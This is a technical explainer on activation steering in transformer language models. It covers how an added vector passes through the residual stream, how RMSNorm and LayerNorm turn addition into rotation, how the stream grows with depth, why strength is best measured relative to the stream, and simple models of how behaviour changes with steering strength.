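# How a Vector Added to a Language Model's Activations Changes What Later Layers Compute

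## Background: the residual stream and the routes an added vector can take

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording its prompt. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next word. To steer the model, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations partway through the stack and lets the remaining layers run as usual. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made such a vector by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for the prompt "Love". Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

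Adding the vector is a simple sum, but its effect depends on the later layers. These layers were not trained with the vector added, and they can pass it along, convert it into something else or cancel it.

### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. The model first looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. That vector starts the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every later layer adds its output. It is 1,600 numbers long in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, and several thousand long in the models that most steering studies now use. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each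 layer reads the stream through a weight matrix and changes it only by addition, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

The layers come in pairs. An attention layer and the MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) after it make up one block, and when researchers speak of "layer 13" they are counting blocks. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters block $\ell$, and $L$ for the number of blocks. Then

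$$\tilde h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}_i\big(N(h^{\ell})\big)$$

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \tilde h_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(N(\tilde h_i^{\ell})\big)$$

Here $N$ is a normalization layer, LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which rescales the stream to a standard size before the next layer takes it as input. A model that normalizes at this point is called "pre-norm". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, omits $N$ from its equations for simplicity. Elhage and colleagues also omit it, because it can be merged into the neighboring weights up to a variable scaling. That scaling matters for steering because an added vector changes it.

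An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and whose outputs add up. With $x_i = N(h_i)$, a single head computes

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)$$

The head computes the query $W_Q x_i$ from the current position and the keys $W_K x_j$ from the current and all earlier positions. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query and key align, and the head then copies more of that position's value $W_V x_j$, which $W_O$ turns back into a vector of the stream's length. Because the head uses queries and keys only to compute the weights, and values only in the weighted sum, Elhage and colleagues divide it into a QK circuit, which determines the positions it reads from, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from them. In most recent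 models, the queries and keys also carry the information about word order, so the stream starts as the token embedding alone.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An MLP layer works on each position alone:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,x)$$

One row of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ form a neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of $x$ with its input weights, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ that pushes most negative values towards zero, and adds its output weights, scaled by the result, to the stream. Many recent models also multiply by a second "gate" projection, which makes the function more complicated but doesn't change the layer's role.

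After the last block the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the normalized stream into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one, which gives the probabilities of the next token:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(h_i^{L})\big)$$

### What steering adds, and where

Steering replaces the stream at some block by

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

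where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A value of $\alpha$ means little without the lengths of $v$ and $h$, since doubling $v$ and halving $\alpha$ changes nothing. The informative quantity is the relative strength $\alpha\lVert v\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, build it into the operation: they add $a\lVert h\rVert w$ with $w$ of length one, so that their $a$ is the relative strength itself.

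Researchers obtain steering vectors in several ways. The commonest is a difference of mean activations. For contrastive activation addition, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, collected multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behavior and one showing its opposite. They ran each question twice, once ending in each answer letter, and averaged the difference at the letter's position:

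$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(h_m^{+} - h_m^{-}\big)$$

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that, of all fixed vectors $v$, this mean has the smallest average squared distance to the individual differences. The proof covers only activations at one layer, not those at later layers or the text the model then writes.

In gradient training, the researcher freezes the model and adjusts the numbers in $v$ until the steered model gives high probability to the wanted responses. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) trained vectors this way on both single responses that express a concept and pairs of responses that differ only in whether they express it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a single vector trained at one layer of a reasoning model recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning, and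 this held for many choices of layer.

A function vector comes from attention heads. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with a few worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. To find the heads that carry the task, they shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted one head's average output from the intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect. The function vector $v_t$ for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

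$$v_t = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_k^{\,t}$$

with $\mathcal{A}$ the set of chosen heads and $\bar a_k^{\,t}$ the average output of head $k$ on the task.

The studies also differ in where they add the vector, which makes their results harder to compare than the shared formula suggests.

| Work | Source of the vector | Positions | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Difference between two prompts | A subset of positions | One, tuned |
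| Panickssery and colleagues | Mean difference over many pairs | Every position after the prompt | One; 13 of 32 works best in Llama 2 7B |
| Todd and colleagues | Summed mean outputs of chosen heads | The last prompt position | One, about a third of the way up |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mean difference or gradient training | Every position, prompt included | One, between 12 and 20 depending on the model |
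| Sadeghi and Becker | Mean difference and variants of it | From the last prompt position onward | One, at about 0.44 of the depth |

Some researchers add a vector at many layers at once, and this can determine whether steering has any effect. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a single layer did not change the model's behavior, but steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output.

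### Three routes to the output

Take one text and run the model on it twice, once as it is and once with $\alpha v$ added at some block. Every layer writes by addition, so the final stream in each run is a plain sum, and subtracting one sum from the other leaves

$$h^{L}(\alpha) = h^{L} + \alpha v + R(\alpha), \qquad R(\alpha) = \sum_{m}\big[o_m(\alpha) - o_m(0)\big]$$

The index $m$ runs over all attention and MLP layers after the point of addition, and $o_m(\alpha)$ is the output of layer $m$ when the strength is $\alpha$. $R(\alpha)$ is the total change in these layers' outputs caused by the vector. The equation is exact at each position that receives the vector, no matter how nonlinear the layers are. At later positions that don't receive it, the $\alpha v$ term drops out, leaving only $R(\alpha)$.

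The residual stream carries the first term, $\alpha v$, unchanged to the unembedding. Apart from rescaling by the final normalization, this term adds the same vector, $\alpha W_U v$, to the logits for every prompt, raising some tokens' logits and lowering others'. This is steering's direct effect. The reprocessed effect comes from $R$ and takes the other two routes.

The vector can change an attention head's queries and keys, which determine which positions the head reads, and its values, which determine what the head copies. Attention is the only way a vector added at one position can affect later positions. After the model has processed a steered prompt, attention at later tokens still uses the altered keys and values, even if the researcher adds nothing further.

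In an MLP, the vector shifts each neuron's input by roughly $\alpha$ times the dot product of $v$ with that neuron's input weights. The effect of this shift depends on the input the neuron already gets from the text. Suppose the shift is +2 and the neuron outputs zero when its input is negative. The neuron stays inactive if the text alone gives it an input of −3, but becomes active if the text gives it −1. The same vector can therefore have different effects in different contexts, which is never possible through the direct route.

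The routes also combine, because a change in one layer's output changes the input to every layer above it. Cheng and colleagues draw the model as a graph in which each edge runs from the output of one component to the input of another. They count 8,790 edges from the steering layer upward in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 195,865 in Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. $R$ can also partly cancel the vector. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by reading a direction and writing its negative. If a layer does this to $v$, then $R$ contains part of $-\alpha v$, and the total no longer contains all of the direct term.

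If $R$ were zero, a given vector would have the same effect no matter which block it was added to, because the same $\alpha v$ would reach the end. Todd and colleagues added the same function vectors at each layer in turn and found strong effects in the early and middle layers and a sharp drop in the late ones. They concluded that the vectors trigger nonlinear computation in later layers. Turner and colleagues saw a similar curve in GPT-2-XL, where a wedding vector worked best at layer 6 and less well after that. Their evidence is weaker because their method takes a new vector from each layer, so the vector and the layer change together.

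### Tools for reading the stream and intervening on it

The logit lens is one of three tools that researchers often use to study what happens between the addition of a vector and the model's output. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one, computing $W_U N(h^{\ell})$, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces it to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. A later variant, the tuned lens, first applies a correction learned for each layer. Researchers also apply the logit lens to a steering vector itself to see which tokens its direct effect promotes.

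A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations. It gives an activation $h$ the score $w^{\top}h$, and the researcher fits the direction $w$ on labeled texts, such as true and false statements, so that the score separates the two groups. Sadeghi and Becker measure a probe by the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high area under the curve shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether any later layer uses it.

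Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, replaces one internal activation in the second run with the corresponding activation from the first, and measures how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a well-known experiment on factual recall. The experimenters add noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which stops the model from predicting "Seattle", and then restore clean activations one at a time. If restoring an activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation carries the fact. For steering, the two runs can use the same text and differ only in whether the researcher has added the vector, as in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues.

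### A fixed vector with variable effects

The same vector $v$ is added whatever the input, but its effects often depend on the input. Panickssery and colleagues presented Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta, with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. When they added a sycophancy vector, the model agreed and gave reasons related to dessert, citing the variety of treats and the cooking and cleaning saved. When they subtracted the vector instead, the model objected to the sugar and fat. Text quality fell at larger multipliers, but within a moderate range the model stayed fluent and on topic.

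Function vectors provide stronger evidence, because the right answer differs for every input. Todd and colleagues added one antonym vector to GPT-J while it completed sentences such as 'The word "x", means', with a different word for x each time. The model produced the opposite of the word in 55.2% of cases, compared with 1.5% without the vector. Across six tasks with no examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions that the model could answer when given examples. A fixed set of changes to the token scores could not produce a different opposite for each word, except by suppressing the competitors of an antonym that already ranked near the top. Todd and colleagues also found that the tokens the logit lens finds in a function vector were not enough on their own to rebuild a working vector.

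But adding a vector often fails to have the intended effect. In Llama 2 13B, Panickssery and colleagues' vector for corrigibility raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, while their sycophancy vector moved it from 0.63 to 0.60, a negligible change on 50 test questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B and found that effects varied from one sample to the next and were unreliable for many of the behaviors. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to induce tasks in any of the Gemma 3 models tested.

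Some of these failures occur where the model clearly represents the concept. For its single-layer steering, *Stories in Space* used the weights of linear probes, at a depth where probes decode the concepts about as well as anywhere in the network. Further probes showed that the concept shifted at the steered layer but the shift vanished a few layers later. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families, and in each model the best direction for decoding a concept differed from the best direction for steering it.

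## Exact algebra: what normalization does to an added vector

Every attention and MLP layer after the point of addition reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, and so does the unembedding. Normalization is therefore the first operation to affect a steering vector on its way into any of them. It is also the only step whose effect we can derive exactly with a few lines of algebra, without an experiment.

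### How normalization turns addition into rotation

Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called the gain. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write it as

$$N(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\odot\gamma$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\gamma$ is the vector of gains and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Before the gain acts, every normalized vector has length $\sqrt d$. If the whole stream were ten times as long, the next layer would receive the same input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore describes the stream's magnitude as "close to free in the forward direction".

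Let $\hat h = h/\lVert h\rVert$ be the direction of the stream. Adding a small $\alpha v$ changes the fraction $h/\lVert h\rVert$ in two ways. The numerator gains $\alpha v$, and the denominator grows by $\hat h^{\top}\alpha v$, which is the part of the addition that points along $h$. Putting the two together gives

$$N(h+\alpha v)-N(h)\;\approx\;\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\,\big(I-\hat h\hat h^{\top}\big)\,\alpha v\,\odot\gamma$$

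Because of the factor $1/\lVert h\rVert$, the effect scales with the relative strength $\alpha\lVert v\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$. The matrix $I-\hat h\hat h^{\top}$ removes the part of $v$ parallel to $h$. That part only changes the length of $h$, and normalization undoes the change.

This approximation holds for small additions, but the exact result is no harder. Split $\alpha v$ into a part of length $a$ along $\hat h$ (negative if it points backwards) and a part of length $b$ along a perpendicular unit vector $e$. The new stream is $(\lVert h\rVert+a)\hat h+b\,e$, and after normalization

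$$N(h+\alpha v)=\sqrt d\,\big(\cos\theta\;\hat h+\sin\theta\;e\big)\odot\gamma,\qquad \tan\theta=\frac{b}{\lVert h\rVert+a}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the old and the new stream. So apart from the gain, the next layer receives a vector of the usual length that has turned from $h$ towards $v$.

Suppose the stream has length 50 and $v$ is perpendicular to it. Then $\tan\theta$ equals the relative strength.

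| Length of the addition | Relative strength | Share of $v$ after normalization | Share of the original stream | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 11° |
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 100 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 500 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 84° |

The shares are $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$, so their squares sum to one. In the first-order formula, the added vector's share equals its relative strength, which is accurate to about 2% at a relative strength of 0.2 but more than twice the exact value at 2. Raising the added vector's length from 10 to 100 multiplies its share by about 4.6, while raising it from 100 to 500 increases the share by only another 11%. Some saturation would therefore occur even if all later layers were linear.

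The fourth column matters as much as the third, because everything the prompt has put into the stream shrinks by that factor. Suppose two tokens' logits differ by 4, which makes one about 55 times as likely as the other. If steering reaches a relative strength of 2 at the final normalization and $v$ contributes equally to both logits, the gap falls to 1.8 and the ratio to about 6, even if no other layer responds. Steering can therefore bring the probabilities of two tokens closer together even when neither is related to the concept. A neuron's input from the text shrinks in the same way, for example from −3 to about −1.3. Treating steering as only a shift in a neuron's input is accurate at low relative strengths.

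The angle between $v$ and the stream also affects the result. An addition of length 25 turns a stream of length 50 by 27° if it is perpendicular. If $v$ makes an angle of 60° with the stream, adding it turns the stream by only 19°, and subtracting it turns the stream by 30°. Adding and subtracting the same vector therefore generally turn the stream by different angles unless the vector is perpendicular to it. Since $h$ points in a different direction at every token, the same $v$ and $\alpha$ also turn the stream further at some positions than at others. If $v$ points exactly against $h$, normalization completely removes the effect of the addition as long as it is shorter than the stream, and the normalized vector flips sign once the addition is longer.

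The gain then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) describe RMSNorm geometrically as mapping the stream onto a sphere and then deforming the sphere into an ellipsoid. Each normalization layer has its own gain, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that in Llama 2 7B both the size and direction of the gain vector change with depth. Two layers can therefore give the steering direction different weight even when they receive the same rotated stream. This doesn't affect the derivation, because multiplying by the gain is linear and can be merged into the next weight matrix.

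LayerNorm, the older version that GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of the coordinates before it rescales, and adds a learned constant at the end. Subtracting the average means multiplying by $P=I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of all ones, so $Ph$ and $Pv$ replace $h$ and $v$ throughout. Any part of $v$ that adds the same number to every coordinate vanishes. With four coordinates, the vector (3, 1, 2, 2) has the same effect as (1, −1, 0, 0), and (2, 2, 2, 2) has none. In a stream of 1,600 coordinates, this removes one of 1,600 directions, which is negligible for most vectors.

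When a researcher deletes part of the stream, the stream gets shorter and normalization enlarges what remains. This accounts for part of the self-repair seen in such experiments.

### Why very strong steering erases the prompt

Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream, but the stream itself keeps $\alpha v$ at full length. A long steering vector therefore reduces how much later layers' outputs turn the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the general point that the same update can turn a short stream substantially but barely turn a long one. In the example above, a layer that writes a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns the unsteered stream by 11°. After steering lengthens the stream to just over 500, the same output turns it by about 1°.

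Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens when $\alpha$ grows without limit. They split the final stream much as before, except that they start from the stream at the steering layer, $h^{\ell}$, so their $R(\alpha)$ contains the later layers' outputs in full rather than only the change in them. Their Proposition 4.1 gives the limit of the logits $y(\alpha)$:

$$y(\alpha)=W_U\,N\big(h^{\ell}+\alpha v+R(\alpha)\big)\;\longrightarrow\;W_U\,N(\pm v)\qquad\text{as }\alpha\to\pm\infty$$

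The proof relies on $R(\alpha)$ staying bounded. However long the stream becomes, normalization gives every attention and MLP layer an input of limited length. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, each of which is a fixed matrix times such an input, so its output has limited length too. An MLP is a continuous function, so its output is also bounded when its input is. Since the model has a finite number of layers, their combined output has a maximum length that is the same for every $\alpha$. Suppose the original stream and all later outputs can never add up to a length of more than 1,000. If $\alpha v$ has length 100,000, they make up at most about 1% of the final stream. The final normalization then divides by the total length, leaving almost only the direction of $v$.

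The prompt enters the formula only through $h^{\ell}$ and $R(\alpha)$. As their share goes to zero, the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Probabilities that ignore the context have a fixed cross-entropy on a given body of text, so the cross-entropy curve levels off at high strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text and found this plateau for large positive and negative $\alpha$. Their theorems about small and moderate strengths concern a simpler model without normalization, in which the probability eventually collapses onto the few tokens that $v$ favors most. In a real transformer, normalization keeps the logits finite, so other tokens retain some probability.

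The logit lens also computes $W_U N(v)$ when a researcher applies it to the steering vector, so the lens's top tokens are the ones that extreme steering would promote. At $\alpha=200$, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most likely tokens for a joy vector, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for a mathematics vector. The top tokens were more closely related to the concept when they steered middle or late layers than when they steered early ones.

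But the limit may be unrelated to the concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to mean-difference vectors from layer 21 of two models. In Gemma 2 9B, the vector for surprise gave "wow", "trembling" and "prelude". In Qwen3 8B, the vector for programming with dates gave "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". At extreme strength, the second vector would push the model towards words about bargaining, regardless of its effect at the strengths people use.

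The proposition applies only at positions that receive the vector, so the prediction at a later, unsteered token need not approach the same limit. In their experiments, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every position of the input. The proposition also doesn't specify how large $\alpha$ has to be. That depends on the length of the stream at the output, which in many models is several times its length at the layer where the vector is added. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding this value of $\alpha$ by experiment and using it as the upper end of the range to search for a good strength.

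### How the stream grows with depth

In 2023 measurements of GPT-2-XL, the length of the residual stream grew by about 4.5% per block between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. If every layer added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the stream would still grow, but only with the square root of the number of layers, so the percentage increase per layer would shrink. A constant percentage means that later layers write longer vectors. In GPT-2-XL, the OV matrices of the attention heads get larger with depth, at roughly the same rate as the attention outputs.

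One hypothesis is that the stream grows as a side effect of normalization. To delete a vector from the stream, a layer has to write its exact negative, but the layer's input carries no direct information about the vector's length. It is easier to add slightly longer new vectors, so that the old one makes up less of the normalized stream. The hypothesis fits GPT-2-XL, but in some models from the research group EleutherAI the stream gets shorter over part of the depth, and its length at the first position in a text often follows a different curve from the rest.

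Newer models also show growth, at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured the increase over a range of layers in three models. The stream grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small (1.111 per layer), 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B (1.077 per layer) and 4.4 in the base version of Qwen3 8B (1.326 per layer). At 33% per layer, the Qwen stream would grow by a factor of 4.4 in about five layers, so that rate can't continue through all 36 blocks. Vu and Nguyen plot the same trend for Qwen 2.5 7B and describe it as exponential.

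Architecture probably explains some of these differences. *LayerRoPE* describes two designs that limit the growth. LayerNorm Scaling multiplies the normalized input of block $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$, and Peri-Norm normalizes each layer's output again before adding it to the stream. Gemma 2 also normalizes its layers' outputs and had the slowest growth of the three models in *Intrinsic Structure*, but three models are too few to establish the cause.

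Growth dilutes a vector that someone adds early. If no later layer touches the vector, its length stays the same while the stream around it gets longer. With a growth factor $g$ per block, a relative strength of $\rho_{\ell}$ at block $\ell$ becomes

$$\rho_m=\rho_{\ell}\,\frac{\lVert h^{\ell}\rVert}{\lVert h^{m}\rVert}=\frac{\rho_{\ell}}{g^{\,m-\ell}}$$

at block $m$. Take a perpendicular vector with a relative strength of 0.5 at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, the layer at which Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best. It turns the stream by 27° there. By layer 41 its relative strength is 0.11, and it turns the stream by 6°.

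Early steering can still work because later layers also respond to the vector, as Todd and colleagues' results indicated. These layers add longer vectors, in proportion to the stream at that depth, so the effect can persist after the original vector is diluted.

Dilution is also too slow to explain some failures. In *Stories in Space*, probes could no longer detect the shift from steering a single layer after a few more layers. At the growth rates in *Intrinsic Structure*, three layers would reduce a vector's relative strength by 20% to 57%. That loss is too small to make the shift disappear, so later layers probably removed some of it.

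Because the stream grows, one value of $\alpha$ also gives different doses at different layers. In Qwen3 8B, the stream's measured length increases from 50 to 220. A unit vector with $\alpha=20$ therefore has a relative strength of 0.4 at the start and 0.09 at the end, and turns the stream by 22° and 5° respectively. The comparison is less simple for a raw mean-difference vector, because its length also varies from layer to layer. A fixed $\alpha$ would give a fixed dose only if the vector grew exactly as fast as the stream, which isn't guaranteed.

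### Setting the strength relative to the stream

Several recent studies therefore express the strength as a fraction of the stream's length. Xenos and colleagues scale the added vector to the stream's length at each token, as Sadeghi and Becker do, so their $\alpha$ is the relative strength. They chose this rule because a single fixed $\alpha$ would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, and so wouldn't transfer between the three models they tested. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For a perpendicular vector, the largest value rotates the stream by 45°, which is far from the point where the prompt no longer matters.

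Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses an average instead of each token's own length. Working with seven behaviors, Raj scales their vectors at each layer to a common length $m_{\ell}$ and measures the average length $r_{\ell}$ of the unsteered stream there. The relative strength is then

$$\eta=|\alpha|\,\frac{m_{\ell}}{r_{\ell}}$$

This rule adds the same vector at every position, so the stream changes direction less at positions where it is unusually long. Xenos and colleagues' rule adjusts for this. The difference between prompts is probably small, since *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the stream's length varied little between prompts in seven models. The difference could be larger for individual tokens, especially at the first position in a text.

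Relative strength lets us compare layers and models without mistaking a larger addition for a better location. Xenos and colleagues write that their $\alpha$ "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model". This is true of the relative length of the added vector, but less true of the rotation, which also depends on the angle between $v$ and the stream, and not true of the effect on behavior.

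Raj's data show most clearly that the effect of a given dose depends on where the vector is added. In four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Raj fixed $\eta$ at 0.20, steered with the vector for one behavior and measured the change in another. Testing all 42 ordered pairs of behaviors at seven depths gave 1,176 measurements. The average size of the change was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, up to six times the averages at the other six depths, which ranged from 0.006 to 0.016. The best layers for steering also differed between models, lying between 35% and 52% of the depth in two Llama models and Mistral 7B, and between 63% and 70% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

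The direct effect can't account for the peak at 42%. At the same relative strength, a vector added later is longer in absolute terms, because the stream is longer there, and it is diluted less afterwards. In GPT-2-XL, a vector added at layer 41 would be 4.7 times as long at the output as one added at layer 6 with the same relative strength. If the direct effect dominated, the total effect should generally increase with depth. The peak before the middle suggests that the layers after the addition produce most of the effect, though Raj computes a new vector at each layer, so the direction changes along with the location.

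Using the same $\alpha v$ at every layer equalizes the direct effect but not the disturbance at the point of addition. Using the same relative strength at every layer does the reverse, so no choice of units equalizes both.

Relative strength $\eta$ predicts the damage better than the benefit. Across 56 settings, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between $\eta$ and the increase in the model's loss on Wikipedia text. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. This fits the algebra, since a larger rotation leaves less of the original stream in every later layer's input, regardless of the vector's direction.

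The change in behavior depends mainly on the direction of the added vector. Raj compared 109 learned interventions with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random ones had almost no effect.

### Rotating the stream instead of adding to it

Vu and Nguyen draw a more radical conclusion from the same algebra. If normalization discards length, then direction is what carries information, and a researcher might as well set the direction outright. Their method chooses a fixed plane, spanned by a feature direction $b_1$ and a second unit vector $b_2$ perpendicular to it. It splits the activation into a part $h_P$ inside the plane and a part $h_Q$ outside it, and turns only the inside part, to a chosen angle $\theta$:

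$$h'=h_Q+\lVert h_P\rVert\,\big(\cos\theta\;b_1+\sin\theta\;b_2\big)$$

The length of the activation doesn't change, and neither does anything outside the plane.

After normalization, ordinary addition of $v$ to $h$ amounts to a rotation in the plane that contains them both. It can't turn the stream further than the angle between $h$ and $v$, which is 90° when they are perpendicular. Deleting a feature from the stream is also a rotation, to exactly 90° from the feature's direction. Angular steering, by contrast, can reach any angle in its plane, including those on the far side of the feature.

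This removes the dependence on the stream's length, so a given angle is the same setting at every layer. Vu and Nguyen also apply the rotation after each normalization layer, twice in every block, so each layer receives a freshly rotated input and the stream's growth can't dilute the rotation. Because the rotation changes only the layers' inputs, the method adds no vector to the stream itself. Within the blocks, its whole effect comes from layers responding to those changed inputs, so it has a reprocessed effect but no direct one. Vu and Nguyen report strong control over behavior with little loss of general ability in tests on Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

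Keeping the length constant is only a small advantage unless the added vector is large relative to the stream. A perpendicular addition lengthens the stream by 2% at a relative strength of 0.2 and by 12% at 0.5. The extra length seriously weakens what later layers write only above a relative strength of about 1. The researcher also still has to choose a setting by trial, the angle instead of $\alpha$.

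Rotation within a fixed plane has a limit that addition doesn't, because it can only redirect $h_P$, the part of the activation already in that plane. If $h_P$ is a tenth as long as the activation, the feature direction's share can't exceed 0.10 at any angle. Adding a perpendicular vector with a relative strength of 1 gives the feature direction a share of 0.71.

This may help explain why rotation did worse than addition when Xenos and colleagues compared them. They asked models to write short texts about everyday activities, steered them towards one of seven emotions, and had another language model rate the emotion from 0 to 100. They counted only settings at which the text stayed fluent and on task. In Qwen3 8B, the unsteered texts scored 19.7, rotation reached 22.3, and adding a mean-difference vector reached 61.9. The gap was just as wide in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It was narrower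 for personality traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotation scored 68.2 and addition 75.2, but the unsteered model already scored 66.9. Part of the gap may come from where the rotation was applied, because Xenos and colleagues name a single intervention layer for each model, while Vu and Nguyen rotate the input to every attention and MLP layer.

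## Idealised models: predicting how behavior changes with steering strength

The algebra of normalization gives the next layer's input, but it doesn't predict how the model's answers change as the steering strength grows, because that depends on every later layer. To predict this, researchers have used models much simpler than a transformer, which leave out normalization, the later layers or both.

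### Log-odds that move in a straight line

Suppose everything after the steering layer were linear. Adding $\alpha v$ would then add $\alpha u_z$ to the logit of each token $z$, where the number $u_z$ depends only on the vector and the weights. The log-odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits:

$$\log\frac{p_a(\alpha)}{p_b(\alpha)}=\log\frac{p_a(0)}{p_b(0)}+\alpha\,(u_a-u_b)$$

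The log-odds therefore change linearly with steering strength. If $a$ and $b$ are the only possible answers and the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ are $x$, the probability of $a$ is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is an S-shaped curve, steepest at a probability of 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1.

Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" for each unit of $\alpha$, and two prompts start at log-odds of −2 and −6.

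| $\alpha$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, log-odds | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First prompt, probability of "Yes" | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Second prompt, log-odds | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second prompt, probability of "Yes" | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount for both prompts, but at $\alpha=2$ the probability rises by 38 percentage points for the first and by less than 2 for the second. A researcher who looked only at probabilities would wrongly conclude that the vector works on the first prompt and fails on the second.

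A transformer is nonlinear, but its log-odds are a smooth function of $\alpha$, and any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough range. A straight line near $\alpha=0$ is therefore weak evidence about the network. How far the line extends and whether its slope is the same for every prompt are more informative.

### Concepts as sets of tokens

Taimeskhanov and colleagues extend the argument from two answers to a whole vocabulary. In their setting a concept is a set of tokens, no token belongs to two concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token $z$ follows a context with probability $a_z$ if the two share a concept and with a smaller probability $b_z$ if they don't. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic, since real texts mix concepts, and abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of words.

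The simplified model has no attention or MLP layers. It stores a freely adjustable vector $h_j$ for each context $c_j$, and a matrix $W$ turns that vector into logits, $Wh_j$. Under the assumption that training succeeded perfectly, the softmax of these logits reproduces the probabilities in the training data. The steering vector is a difference of means. It equals the average of $h_j$ over a set $P$ of $q$ contexts from the target concept, minus the average over a set $N$ of $q$ contexts from outside it.

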